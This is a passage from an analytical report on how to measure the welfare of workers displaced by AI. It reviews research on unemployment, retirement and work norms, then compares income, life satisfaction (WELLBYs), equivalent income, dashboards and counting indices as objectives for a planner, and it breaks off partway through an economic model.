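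Other explanations are possible. A pension usually lasts for life, while unemployment benefits can come with conditions, so people may have felt more secure, as David Fryer's theory would predict. They could also stop applying for jobs. Hetschko and colleagues accounted for recent job search, health, changes in income and home ownership, and still found that unemployed men gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. The extra gain was close to zero for women without earlier spells of unemployment. This fits an explanation based on norms, since men have traditionally faced a stronger expectation to have a job, whereas a more secure income should have helped women too.

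The choice to retire explains little of this result. German law required many of these people to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension, because they were on means-tested benefits. According to a summary of robustness checks by Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, the gain was even larger among people whose retirement was imposed from outside. Being forced out of unemployment can help people if they move into an accepted role, even though being forced out of a job seems to hurt.

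In *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, van de Kraats, Galama and Lindeboom (2022) studied men aged 50 to 70 in ten European countries. They used the share of men of the same age who had retired to measure how acceptable it was not to work. As that share rose, the mental health of men without jobs gradually improved, and it caught up with other men's at about the age when everyone had retired. More of the jobless men also began to describe themselves as retired. The researchers tested whether a more secure income, or having more friends free during the day, could explain the improvement, and concluded that neither could.

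A later version of the study, the Tinbergen Institute's *Why Life Gets Better after Age 50, for Some* (2025), reports that depression among unemployed men fell by 23 percentage points after they reached their country's earliest pension age. (Chan and colleagues give this as 23 per cent, which would be a much smaller change.) The researchers found no such improvement among unemployed women, employed men or people on disability benefits.

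Retirement closed only about a third of the gap in life satisfaction between the German groups, so norms can't explain all of it. The rest may reflect differences in income, health and education. In a VoxEU article, the German researchers go further, claiming that retirement returns the unemployed to their level of satisfaction before they last lost a job, and that lost identity therefore accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm. If this is right for older men, much of the harm that income does not explain comes from a norm that society could change.

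### If displacement becomes widespread

The expectation to work also seems to be weaker where many people have no job. In a British study by Andrew Clark, unemployment did less harm to people whose partner was also out of work or who lived in a region with high unemployment. For men of prime working age, it did no measurable harm where at least 20 per cent of people in the area were unemployed. Researchers have found similar patterns in Germany, Australia and South Africa. Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive measured the expectation to work more directly, using a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Where fewer people had voted for the cuts, the gap in wellbeing between the employed and the unemployed was smaller.

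Mass displacement might hurt each person less than losing a job does today. Chan and colleagues expect the psychological harm of being out of work to ease if most of society stops working, but to persist if AI displaces only some groups.

However, these studies measure modest differences between places, and a planner who extrapolates from them could be misled. People who find joblessness hardest may move away from depressed regions, leaving behind those who mind it less. Higher unemployment also sometimes makes people with jobs less happy, perhaps because they fear for their jobs or feel unable to leave bad ones, and this narrows the gap between them and the unemployed. If the average happiness of people with jobs fell from 7.2 to 6.8 while that of the unemployed stayed at 6, the gap would shrink by a third without anyone being better off.

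Marienthal is a counterexample, although its people were also desperately poor. The Danish plant closures are another, because they raised mortality more where unemployment was high. Public support also matters. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work.

Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, raises a more basic doubt about today's evidence, which is that researchers have measured the link between work and wellbeing only in societies built around work, where people prepare for it in youth and retire from it in old age. If most adults had no job, they might find meaning in whatever else filled their time. This is a good reason not to treat the harm of displacement as constant in a planner's objective. It doesn't justify assuming in advance that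 the harm will be zero, because the norm of working could take decades to change, and the first people displaced would still live under it.

### What workers say their jobs are worth

Retirees and lottery winners are special groups. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed a broader group of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs, of Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked them how important various features of a job were and sorted 6,224 of them by the kind of feature they valued most.

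| Profile | What the person values most | Share | Would refuse 120% of salary to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 17% |

The profiles are spread fairly evenly across incomes and occupations. The intrinsic group makes up 32 per cent of people with low household incomes and 34 per cent of those with high ones, and it includes 38 per cent of professionals and 33 per cent of craft workers. Many people who are not well-paid professionals would therefore also lose something besides money if they lost their work.

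But the 26 per cent is probably too low. About a third of the people in the table gave their top score to more than one kind of benefit, and Jacobs broke ties by choosing the kind that fewer workers rated that highly. Someone who rated both pay and purpose "very important" throughout was therefore placed in the intrinsic group.

The last column comes from a series of hypothetical offers. Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income of 60 per cent of their salary, then 70 per cent, and so on up to 120, with benefits such as health care and pensions preserved. The lowest income $T^*$ that someone would accept should satisfy

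$$T^* = M + \frac{N_W - N_{NW}}{\alpha}.$$

$M$ is the person's pay, $N_W$ is everything else they get from the job, $N_{NW}$ is what they would have in its place, and $\alpha$ is the value of an extra euro to them. Suppose the claims handler earns 3,000 euros a month. If, pay aside, her job is worth 300 euros a month more to her than what she would do without it, she needs 3,300 euros a month to leave. If she would rather be free of the job and values that at 600 euros a month, she will leave for 2,400.

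Just over half of workers would leave work if paid 80 per cent of their salary, and about three quarters would if paid 100 per cent. One in five would refuse even 120 per cent. The share who would refuse is similar across income groups, at 21 per cent among people with low incomes, 18 per cent in the middle and 22 per cent at the top. It is 29 per cent in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of urban graduates, and between 16 and 18 per cent in the other three countries.

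Taken literally, the formula implies that most workers value their free time more than everything their job offers besides pay. This can be consistent with the finding that most people prize purpose, companionship or recognition at work, because the profiles only rank what people value in a job. They don't record whether these benefits outweigh drawbacks such as boredom and early mornings, or whether someone could find the same companionship elsewhere.

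Many respondents may also have had another job in mind. When Jacobs asked what people would do on a basic income after losing their current role, 55 per cent of the status-driven group and 39 per cent of the transactional group said they would look for paid work or start a business. In the intrinsic group, 57 per cent said they would volunteer or care for someone. Willingness to leave a job for money is therefore weak evidence that a person would be content if no job were available.

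Nobody in the survey had to act on an answer, so people who said they would turn down 120 per cent of their salary gave up no money, and those who said they would accept didn't have to live for years without work. The refugees in Bangladesh who gave up real money to keep working are better evidence, though from a very different setting. Answers may also depend on fear. People who thought AI was more likely to replace them asked for less, by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs can't tell which caused which, but anyone who expects to lose a job anyway has reason to accept a poor offer. A planner that set compensation by such answers could end up paying least to the people most at risk.

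The survey's most useful result for a system designer may be that personal characteristics are poor predictors of the income people want. Among people who accepted some offer, a model with their profile, occupation, income, age, sex, education, hours, country and perceived threat from AI explained about 5 per cent of the variation in the income they wanted. An employment office already knows most of these things about a jobseeker, but it would still have to ask her what income she wants.

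### Whether jobs are good for people

Philosophers disagree about whether people who would gladly leave their jobs would lose something valuable besides pay. Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that work also gives people excellence at something difficult, a community and the chance to contribute to society, among other goods. They think a society should care how these goods are distributed, as it does with income. Post-work writers reply that many jobs provide few of them. John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that much of today's work is bad for the people who do it and welcomes its automation. The anthropologist David Graeber described well-regarded jobs that the people doing them consider pointless.

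Surveys give some support to both sides. Susskind cites one in which almost 40 per cent of British workers thought their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, and American surveys in which nearly 70 per cent of workers were not engaged in their work. Yet 81 per cent of the workers in Jacobs's survey were satisfied with their jobs. These figures don't conflict, because a person can be satisfied with a pointless job that pays well and ends at five, but no single figure settles the argument.

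The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Gheaus and Herzog accept that the distribution of these goods at work would matter less if people spent much less time in paid jobs. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns develop this point in *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, where they consider five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaning and social contribution. People with a guaranteed income and free time could in principle get the first four elsewhere. For example, an amateur can become an excellent runner even if robots provide all professional sport.

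Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think contribution is the only good that belongs to work by its nature, because they define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not anyone pays for it. Someone who loses her job can therefore still contribute as long as somebody needs something she can do. If machines met nearly every need, she could no longer contribute much, but Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that contribution might then stop mattering morally. That may be right as a claim about justice, but it is less convincing about wellbeing, since for someone who wants to be needed, no longer being needed could itself be the loss. They expect care work to resist automation, and they argue that people should share its burdens equally. If care work does resist automation, some ways of being needed would survive.

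People can be free in principle to find recognition and activity outside work and still lack them. The long-term unemployed in Gramatneusiedl were free to join a club or learn a craft, yet the job guarantee brought them more of both. Most retirees manage better, but they have pensions and a role that others respect.

Susskind concludes that work can be enough to give a life meaning but is not necessary for it, and that the link varies with the person, the job and the period. In ancient Thebes, for example, a citizen who had practised a trade in the previous ten years could not hold office. Susskind points out that economists who prefer jobs to a basic income often assume, without saying so, that people find little meaning outside a job. People who care for relatives or volunteer are evidence against this assumption.

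The dispute is also political, because many liberals hold that a state should stay neutral between ideas of a good life. John Rawls left meaningful work off his list of the basic goods that a just society distributes, although he thought people wanted it. Susskind doubts that a state can stay neutral if there are too few jobs, because people who want to work can no longer act on that preference. Paying everyone to stay at home and giving everyone a job would each suit a different idea of the good life. A system can at least avoid deciding for people by asking each person what they wanted and what they now have.

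### What a system has to record

The four people below would have the same employment status and income. They all used to handle insurance claims and now receive 3,000 euros a month. The last column is a forecast based on the evidence above.

| Person | Would have kept the job at the same pay? | What she has in its place | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 63, had planned to retire this year | No | A pensioner's status, two hours of volunteering a week | Little or none |
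| Aged 45, lives alone | Yes | Nothing regular | A large loss |
| Aged 36, wanted to be at home with a small child | No | Full-time care of the child | Little now, but a serious risk if the payments stop |
| Aged 38, training as a nurse | Yes | A timetable, classmates and the prospect of a respected job | A loss, but probably a smaller one |

Personnel files are a poor source for whether someone left work by choice. Companies often record a departure as voluntary when the employee took severance to avoid dismissal. It is better to ask the person whether she would have stayed if the job had remained open on the same terms, and to ask soon after she leaves, before her later mood affects her answer. The record should also include whether she could return to paid work if she wanted to, since someone who left freely may later want to go back and be unable to.

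The five latent benefits can serve as a checklist for the third column, provided that the questions are about the benefit and not its source. "Does anyone rely on you to be somewhere at a set time?" works equally well for an accountant, a carer and a chorister. The system should also record how long a person's income is secure and whether people around them accept their reason for not having a job, because a student and an unemployed person may spend similar days and feel very differently about them. One interview is enough for the question about choice, but the questions about what has replaced the job need repeating every year or so, because courses end, children start school and choirs disband.

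## Choosing a measure of welfare: income, life satisfaction, equivalent income or a dashboard

A designer who collected these answers would still need a rule for deciding whether a displaced worker is better or worse off than before. Income leaves out most of the answers. With life satisfaction, the worker weighs everything herself and gives a single rating. Equivalent income converts her situation into a sum of money that reflects her own priorities. A dashboard shows several indicators side by side, and readers decide how to weigh them.

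### Income adjusted for inequality

Disposable income is what a household has after taxes and benefits. An average hides who has the money, so economists often adjust it for inequality. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, gives a standard formula:

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{1-\rho}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s income, and $\rho$ sets how much inequality counts against a society. $W$ is the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The first section compared a policy that leaves two people with 10,000 and 90,000 with one that gives each 40,000. The equal policy scores 40,000 whatever $\rho$ is. The unequal one scores 50,000 if $\rho$ is 0, 40,000 if it is 0.5, and 18,000 if it is 2.

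Surveys cannot determine the right value of $\rho$. In *Beyond GDP*, Decancq and Schokkaert (2014) point out that if a planner based $\rho$ on public opinion, inequality would stop mattering as soon as people stopped caring about each other. They treat the choice of $\rho$ as a question of justice and recommend checking whether other values of $\rho$ change the result.

The case for income is that it is neutral between ways of life, as the first section described, and reliable. An employer, a bank and a tax office often hold records of the same payment, which makes a false figure hard to sustain. Payroll data can also show a fall in income within a month. International figures are much slower and have gaps. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports that only 70 to 80 countries have supplied data on household disposable income, and that countries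 update their inequality figures once every three years on average. The UN Secretary-General appointed the group's 14 economists and statisticians in May 2025 to recommend measures of progress that complement GDP.

The main objection to income as a measure of welfare is that it ignores the non-monetary side of wellbeing. Blanchet and Fleurbaey make this point in *Building Indicators for Inclusive Growth and its Sustainability*, while accepting that real income is clearly connected with wellbeing. Income also isn't completely neutral between people's preferences. A nurse who cuts her week from five days to four because she would rather paint on Fridays counts as a fifth worse off, although she chose the change.

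Adding free time to income, valued at a person's hourly wage, could correct for this, but it would repeat the tax planners' mistake of treating every hour without work as a gain. If the claims handler lost the job but kept full pay, their measured income would double from 3,000 to 6,000 euros a month.

Any measure of displacement should include income, but income is not enough by itself. The argument that people with enough money can buy whatever else they need assumes that money replaces what a job provides, and the cash trials leave open whether it does.

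### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

A life-satisfaction rating can reflect losses that no designer thought of, because the person giving it decides what matters. It also costs little to collect, since it takes only one survey question.

To use such ratings in cost-benefit analysis, economists count WELLBYs. A WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale, for one person, for one year. If a course raises the satisfaction of fifty displaced workers by 0.4 points for two years, it produces 50 × 0.4 × 2 = 40 WELLBYs.

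In its 2021 guidance, the UK Treasury values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the price the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the upper from research on how much extra income raises satisfaction. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the course is worth £520,000, which officials can compare with its cost. A year of unemployment that lowers someone's rating by 1.2 points, as it did for German men, counts as a loss of £15,600.

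This is far less than the millions of euros that the German panel seemed to imply, because the Treasury assumes that income has a much larger effect on satisfaction. At £13,000 per point, someone with an income of £30,000 would gain a whole point of satisfaction from a 43 per cent rise. Yearly panels find a much smaller effect, probably in part because they measure income badly. The Treasury's figure is therefore as much a decision about what a government will pay for wellbeing as an estimate of what people would pay.

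### Whether the ratings are valid

In an American study by Alan Krueger and David Schkade, women rated their lives twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation between the two ratings was about 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. One person's rating is therefore too noisy to guide decisions about that person, but the noise largely averages out in groups. Ratings typically have a standard deviation of about 2 points across people. A survey therefore needs around 250 displaced workers and 250 others to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the groups' average ratings, and more than 6,000 in each group to detect a tenth of a point.

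The ratings also predict what people do. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that those who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood later. The likelihood rose by roughly the same amount with each step down the scale.

The evidence is mixed on whether people want the lives they would rate highest. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (Da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues, 2026) describes an American survey in which about 2,700 people compared pairs of possible lives, such as one with more sleep and one with more pay. They mostly chose the life they expected to be more satisfied with. But when medical students ranked the hospitals where they might train, the trade-offs in their choices differed substantially from those in their expected satisfaction. Some people also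 consider their family's situation when they rate their own lives.

Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more basic objection in 2019. Someone who gives a rating of 8 feels better than at 7, but we don't know by how much, so the numbers are only ranks. Suppose one plan leaves two workers at 6 and 6, and another leaves them at 4 and 9. The second plan has the higher average, 6.5. But if the step from 6 down to 4 is twice as large as the numbers imply, the worker at 4 should count as a 2. The second plan's average is then 5.5, below the first plan's 6. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and showed that plausible ways of stretching the scale could reverse the results in each.

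Stretching the scale can't reverse every comparison. If one plan leaves workers at 5 and 7 and another leaves them at 6 and 8, the second is better however large the steps are, provided everyone uses the scale in the same way. Kaiser and Oswald's results also suggest that people space their answers fairly evenly. So the objection only slightly weakens the finding that unemployed people are less satisfied on average. It is more serious for the WELLBY, which assumes a rise from 3 to 4 is worth the same as one from 8 to 9.

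Bond and Lang also doubt that everyone uses the scale in the same way. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, likewise warns that people with identical circumstances and priorities may use it differently. Researchers sometimes test for this by asking everyone to rate the life of the same fictional person. If Anna gives it a 7 and Bernd gives it a 5, Bernd may be a harsher marker, or he may care more about something the fictional person lacks. The test therefore works only if people agree about what makes a good life.

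One person's use of the scale can also change over time. Fleurbaey describes work by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik on why average life satisfaction in the United States has barely risen over the decades. When people look back, they consistently judge that their lives have improved, even though they give about the same rating as before. Prati and Senik infer that people's standards have risen with their circumstances. When the two researchers instead add up the improvements people report, satisfaction grows about as fast as GDP. Memory is unreliable, and people may like to think they have made progress, but flat ratings are still weak evidence that lives have not improved.

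Hedonic adaptation causes a related problem, because people in bad circumstances may learn to expect less. The economist Amartya Sen wrote that someone hungry and ill can still report being happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". Decancq and Schokkaert cite people who lost a limb and have largely regained their earlier satisfaction, yet still express a strong aversion to disability. This could mean that their ratings don't reflect a real loss, or that they now live well but would still prefer to have the limb back.

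Adaptation is a smaller problem for research on unemployment than for much other research. In twenty years of German panel data, Andrew Clark and colleagues found results consistent with complete adaptation to marriage, divorce and the death of a partner, but little sign that men adapt to unemployment. However, most people around these men had jobs. If AI displaced most workers in a region, the standards they use to judge their lives might fall together. Rising ratings could then mean that people had found good ways to live without jobs or that they had stopped hoping for anything better. A survey could help distinguish these explanations by also asking people to compare their lives with five years ago and recording facts such as how often they see other people.

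### Equivalent income

Equivalent income avoids the problem of levels by asking what people would trade. It is the income that, combined with reference levels of health, work and so on, a person would find as good as their actual situation. Suppose the claims handler, who receives 3,000 euros a month without working, would give up 500 of it to have her old job's company, routine and standing back. Her equivalent income is 2,500 euros. In general,

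$$y_i^* = y_i - \text{WTP}_i,$$

where $y_i$ is actual income and $\text{WTP}_i$ is what the person would be willing to pay to reach the reference levels.

Decancq and Schokkaert derive equivalent income from two principles. If someone finds two situations equally good, their welfare should count as equal in both. And if two people have the best possible health, work and other non-income conditions, the one with more money is better off. The second principle is debatable, but some rule of this kind is necessary to compare people who want different things.

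The measure has two advantages over a life-satisfaction rating. If the claims handler feels better only because she expects less from life, her rating rises, but the 500 euros need not change. The measure also allows for a colleague who was glad to leave the same job, because the reference level can be each person's own ideal. If the colleague's ideal is a life without a job, her equivalent income is the full 3,000 euros, although she has the same income as the claims handler and is also out of work.

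It is hard to find out what people would pay. Economists can sometimes infer it from their choices, such as whether they accept longer hours for more money, but a displaced worker did not choose to lose her job. Da Costa and colleagues review other methods.

The most direct way to find out how much people value working conditions, health and housing is to ask them. In a Belgian survey of 1,857 people, respondents chose how much monthly spending they would give up for a year to have ideal working conditions, using a card with amounts from 0 to more than 1,500 euros. They answered similar questions about health and housing. Such questions are hard to answer. When researchers around Marseille asked people what perfect health would be worth to them, a fifth refused to answer or didn't know. In another study, some people couldn't see why they would spend less after getting healthier, because they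 believed better health would let them spend more.

In choice experiments, people instead choose between pairs of imaginary lives, and researchers infer the trade-offs from many such choices. A British survey of about 7,000 people used lives described by seven features, including employment and loneliness. Here too, respondents don't have to live with their choices. More than half of the 57 studies in one review found that imaginary choices differed significantly from real ones. In another review, of environmental research, 45 per cent of the estimates changed when the survey's design changed slightly.

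The third method extracts the trade-offs from life-satisfaction data. This may seem odd after so many objections to the ratings, but it uses only the relative effects of income and other things on them. If Bernd marks everything two points lower than Anna, the difference drops out. With the notation from the section on job loss, where $\beta$ is the effect of log income and $\gamma$ the harm of unemployment at a given income, an unemployed person's equivalent income is

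$$y^* = y\, e^{-\gamma/\beta}.$$

This equivalent income is actual income divided by the multiple $m$ that would have compensated the person, so it is just as sensitive to errors in $\beta$. Decancq and Schokkaert estimated the effects from about 52,000 interviews in 18 European countries. For men over 48 without higher education, $\gamma$ is 0.820 and $\beta$ is 0.375, which gives an unemployed man with 3,000 euros a month an equivalent income of about 337 euros. For women without higher education, the figures are 0.595 and 0.419, which give about 725 euros. The main German model in the earlier section would give less than two euros.

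The method also assumes that people give higher ratings to the situations they would prefer, an assumption nobody can test directly. It yields only one set of priorities for each broad group, such as women without higher education, even though the measure's main attraction is that it respects individual differences.

Estimates of how much people value things other than income depend heavily on the method used. In a separate online survey of almost 2,000 French people, da Costa, Fleurbaey and colleagues tried four methods of measuring how much respondents valued health and social contact, and the results differed widely. In other comparisons, estimates based on life satisfaction are often much higher than what people say they would pay.

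An AI planner also needs a formula that predicts how people would value a new situation, because it has to score policies that nobody has lived under. Asking people directly captures their individual priorities, but only for the change that the question describes. Statistical models can predict how people would value new situations, but only from group averages.

Equivalent income can nevertheless change conclusions about whole countries. Between 2008 and 2010, Sweden's average income fell by 1.25 per cent a year, but its average equivalent income, which took account of health, unemployment, social contact and safety, rose by 5.11 per cent a year. In France, income fell by 1.53 per cent a year and equivalent income by 6.42 per cent. The income data were crude, because people only reported which tenth of the income distribution they were in, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Much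 of this research also comes from a small circle of economists who favour the measure, although they discuss its faults openly in their own review.

### The UN dashboard

Dashboards avoid these difficulties by reporting each measure separately. Their supporters can also point out that a single number hides what has gone wrong. If a town's score falls, officials need to know whether people have lost money or companionship before they can respond.

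The UN High-Level Expert Group proposes 31 indicators for every country, close to half of them from the Sustainable Development Goals. They cover peace, human rights and the environment as well as people's lives. Several are relevant to job displacement, including disposable income, life satisfaction, loneliness and the share of time spent on unpaid housework and care. Another is labour underutilisation, which counts the unemployed, workers who want more hours, and people who want a job but aren't looking or can't start. Unlike the unemployment rate, it therefore includes discouraged workers.

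The group writes that work provides "a sense of dignity and self-realization" as well as money. A comparison with Jahoda's five latent benefits of employment shows that the group's indicators include little of this.

| Latent benefit | Closest UN indicator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time structure | Share of time spent on unpaid housework and care | Whether the day has a shape |
| Social contact | Share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day | Loss of company that doesn't make someone lonely |
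| Status and identity | Share of people who report discrimination or harassment | Loss of standing, which usually involves neither |
| Regular activity | Labour underutilisation; young people outside work, education and training | Volunteering, choirs and most other unpaid activity |
| Shared purpose | None | Whether anyone depends on what the person does |

Life satisfaction might fall if people lost any of these benefits, but it would not show which one they had lost. Figures for several indicators also arrive with an average delay of two to four years, and an AI system could replace a whole occupation in that time. Only 46 per cent of countries measure unpaid care time, and they do so once every five years on average.

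A national dashboard can be faster. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes 59 measures every year and seven headline measures every quarter. Its September 2026 report, *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being*, found that GDP per head had risen and that fewer people had low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But health had worsened, a larger share of young people were outside work, education and training, and only about one person in four trusted the government. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether people in Britain are better off overall.

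When a decision depends on how a dashboard's indicators are weighed against each other, somebody has to choose the weights. Fleurbaey argues that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard is already using weights. Suppose an official slows automation whenever each extra 1 per cent of income would come with more than 500 additional lonely people. That official is treating 1 per cent of income as worth 500 additional lonely people, without publishing that weight. Decancq and Schokkaert add that hidden weights can shift from one decision to the next and tend to favour whatever is easiest to count.

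Dashboards also don't show whether the same people suffer several losses. For example, two towns might each have two displaced workers. In the first town, one worker has lost companionship and the other has lost social standing. In the second, one worker has lost both and the other has lost neither. Both dashboards would show that half of displaced workers have lost companionship and half have lost social standing. To tell the towns apart, a statistician has to combine each person's answers before averaging across people.

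### Why the experts could not agree on one number

The UN group wanted a headline number to publish alongside GDP, but its members did not reach a consensus on one. They point out that any such number requires a judgement about how bad inequality is, a way to combine things measured in different units, and a weight for each. Reasonable people make these choices differently, which can markedly change the result.

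The group distinguishes normative weights from data-driven ones, which a statistical procedure derives from patterns in the data. One common procedure gives high weights to indicators that rise and fall together, but correlation doesn't show how much an indicator matters. If displaced workers usually lose company and standing at the same time, for example, both would get high weights, even if losing their sense of purpose hurt them more.

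Normative weights are based on a judgement about how much each dimension of welfare matters. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, which is easy to explain but arbitrary. Experts or citizens can instead debate the weights, although the outcome depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question. Researchers can also derive the weights from people's own priorities, using the methods that equivalent income requires.

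The group considered two headline numbers. One is income adjusted for inequality, which countries could calculate now. The other, proposed in 2026 by Benoît Decerf, Marc Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Nora Lustig, starts from the same adjusted income and reduces it wherever a country falls short of a benchmark, for example the median country, in areas such as health or environmental quality. A hypothetical average income of 30,000 might fall to 27,000 after the inequality adjustment and to 25,650 after a 5 per cent penalty for poor health.

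This index resembles equivalent income but applies to countries. Researchers have estimated the weight for life expectancy, but many other weights, including any for standing or purpose, don't exist yet. The index had strong supporters in the UN group, including Lustig, who co-chaired it, and Graham, who edited its report, but it did not persuade everyone.

Because people disagree about what a good society is, Fleurbaey would replace the single number with one for each main school of thought, each with its own dashboard. Utilitarians would get total life satisfaction, and egalitarians something like equivalent income with extra weight on the worst off. For libertarians, he suggests dividing each person's income after tax and benefits by what they earn in the market. The claims handler earns nothing in the market, so calculating her score would mean dividing by zero. Measures designed for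 economies where most people work may fail in such basic ways when many people live on transfers.

### Counting what people lack

A counting index combines each person's results on a dashboard's indicators without converting them into money. The most widely used method comes from the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. A designer gives each indicator a weight and a minimum, such as seeing people outside the family at least two days a week. Anyone below the minimum is deprived on that indicator. The designer then decides how much the weights of a person's deprivations must add up to before the index counts that person as deprived overall.

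Suppose there are six equally weighted indicators, income and the five latent benefits, and the index counts anyone deprived on at least two. Of 100 displaced workers, 40 meet this condition, and on average they are deprived on three of the six. The index multiplies the share of people by the average share of deprivations:

$$M = H \times A = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

If one of the 40 loses another benefit, $A$ rises, which raises the index, whereas a simple headcount would stay at 40. The index would also differ between the two towns above, because only the second has a worker who lacks two things.

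The method needs only yes-or-no answers, so Bond and Lang's objection about the size of the steps doesn't apply. But the index ignores any change that doesn't cross a minimum. For example, someone who used to have company six days a week and now has it only two isn't counted as deprived. The weights and minimums are also matters of judgement.

The choice of indicators matters as much as the method. The UN dashboard includes a global poverty index that uses this approach, but it measures things such as schooling, electricity and clean water, so it would not count anyone in the claims handler's position as poor. Some governments have adapted the method to their own priorities. *Beyond GDP*, a summary from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), describes a proposed index, modelled on Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index, that would include community and psychological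 health.

### Questionnaires for the latent benefits

Designers can measure the latent benefits with an existing questionnaire, the Latent and Manifest Benefits scale, which Peter Creed and other psychologists in Australia published in 2005. It has 36 items, six for each of Jahoda's five benefits and six for financial strain. Other researchers later shortened it to 18 items.

The meta-analysis by Paul and colleagues is good evidence that questions like these distinguish people with jobs from people without them. There is less evidence that a person's scores change when their life changes. The best evidence of this comes from the small randomised comparison in Gramatneusiedl, where the gains on three of the five latent benefits could have been due to chance.

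Low mood can also bias the answers. One safeguard is to add factual questions, such as how many days last week the person had to be somewhere at a set time. The scale has no established cut-off below which a person needs help, so anyone who uses it in a counting index has to choose one. It has been tested enough to compare groups of displaced workers, but not to decide one person's benefits or place on a programme.

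### One displaced worker under each measure

Suppose the public fund pays the claims handler only 90 per cent of her old income, and she has more leisure, less status and fewer contacts. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | In her job | Displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,000 euros | 2,700 euros |
| Free hours a week | 30 | 70 |
| Standing, as she rates it from 0 to 10 | 7 | 4 |
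| Days a week with company outside the family | 5 | 1 |
| Life satisfaction | 7.2 | 6.4 |

**Income** falls by 10 per cent, the same as if she had kept her job and taken a pay cut of 300 euros.

**Life satisfaction** falls by 0.8 points, or 0.8 WELLBYs a year, which the Treasury would value at £10,400. The rating shows only this total. Suppose research on similar people attributes −0.05 points to the lost income, +0.35 to the free time, −0.70 to the lost standing and −0.40 to the lost company. The lost income then explains about a sixteenth of the net fall.

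**Equivalent income** depends on how the researcher estimates it. Take her old hours, standing and company as the reference levels, so that her equivalent income in the job was 3,000 euros. If she says she would now give up 400 euros a month to return to them, it has fallen to 2,300. If the researcher instead uses the life-satisfaction effects above, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the three changes apart from income add up to −0.75 points, and the result is

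$$2{,}700 \times e^{-0.75/0.5} \approx 602 \text{ euros}.$$

A colleague in the same circumstances might need an extra 300 euros a month to go back. Her equivalent income is then 3,000 euros, so she has lost nothing.

**A dashboard** shows three falls and one rise in her circumstances, as well as a fall in life satisfaction, but doesn't combine them into a total. The UN's indicators would miss much of the change. If she has stopped wanting a job and doesn't feel lonely, they would show the fall in her income and life satisfaction but not her loss of standing and company.

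**A counting index** records two deprivations and so counts her as deprived, if it uses the six indicators above with minimums of 5 for standing and two days a week for company. If she joined a choir that met on a second day, she would have only one deprivation and the index would no longer count her, although her life would have changed very little.

For tracking displacement, the most workable choice is to combine income, the life-satisfaction question and a short set of questions about the latent benefits. Surveys should collect all three from the same people to identify those who have suffered several losses at once. Equivalent income is in principle the best of the four measures for comparing people who want different things. But until different methods of estimating it give more consistent results, its main use is to test whether a decision would still look right if people's priorities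 differed from what the designer assumed.

| Measure | What it detects | How fast | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income adjusted for inequality | Lost pay, and whether it falls on the poor | Within a month from payroll data; up to three years for many countries' inequality figures | Low where tax records exist |
| Life satisfaction and WELLBYs | The net effect of all losses and gains, as people judge it | As soon as a survey can reach people after the job loss | One question, but hundreds of people for a half-point difference |
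| Equivalent income | The size of the loss in money, by people's own priorities | Months for a new survey | High: difficult interviews or very large datasets |
| Dashboard | Which parts of life have changed, if it has the right indicators | Quarterly at best; two to four years late for several UN indicators | Moderate to high, depending on the number of surveys |
| Counting index | People who lack several things at once | As fast as its slowest indicator | Moderate: the same people must answer every question |
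| Latent-benefit scale | Which of the job's unpaid benefits people have lost or replaced | As soon as a survey can reach people | 18 to 36 questions per person |

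## Turning the measure into an objective for managing displacement

A planner that acts on income, life satisfaction and the latent benefits needs a rule for trading them off. The rule would be much simpler if income were enough. The best argument that it is enough is that, although jobs provide more than pay, a planner doesn't have to count the rest.

### The case for income alone

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, model how a society should share out work and money as machines drive wages down. In the basic version, a person's welfare is

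$$u = v(c - c_0) + g(1 - h).$$

Here $c$ is what she consumes, $c_0$ is what she needs to survive and $h$ is the share of her time she spends working. The function $v$ gives the value of money, and $g$ gives the value of free time. Her consumption is $c = wh + T$, where $w$ is what she could earn by working all the time and $T$ is income from other sources, such as dividends or a benefit.

If $T + w$ is below $c_0$, she can't survive however hard she works. If $T$ alone is below $c_0$ but her wage can cover the rest, she works out of need. Once $T$ exceeds $c_0$, she works only if $w$ is above the threshold

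$$\bar{w} = \frac{g'(1)}{v'(T - c_0)},$$

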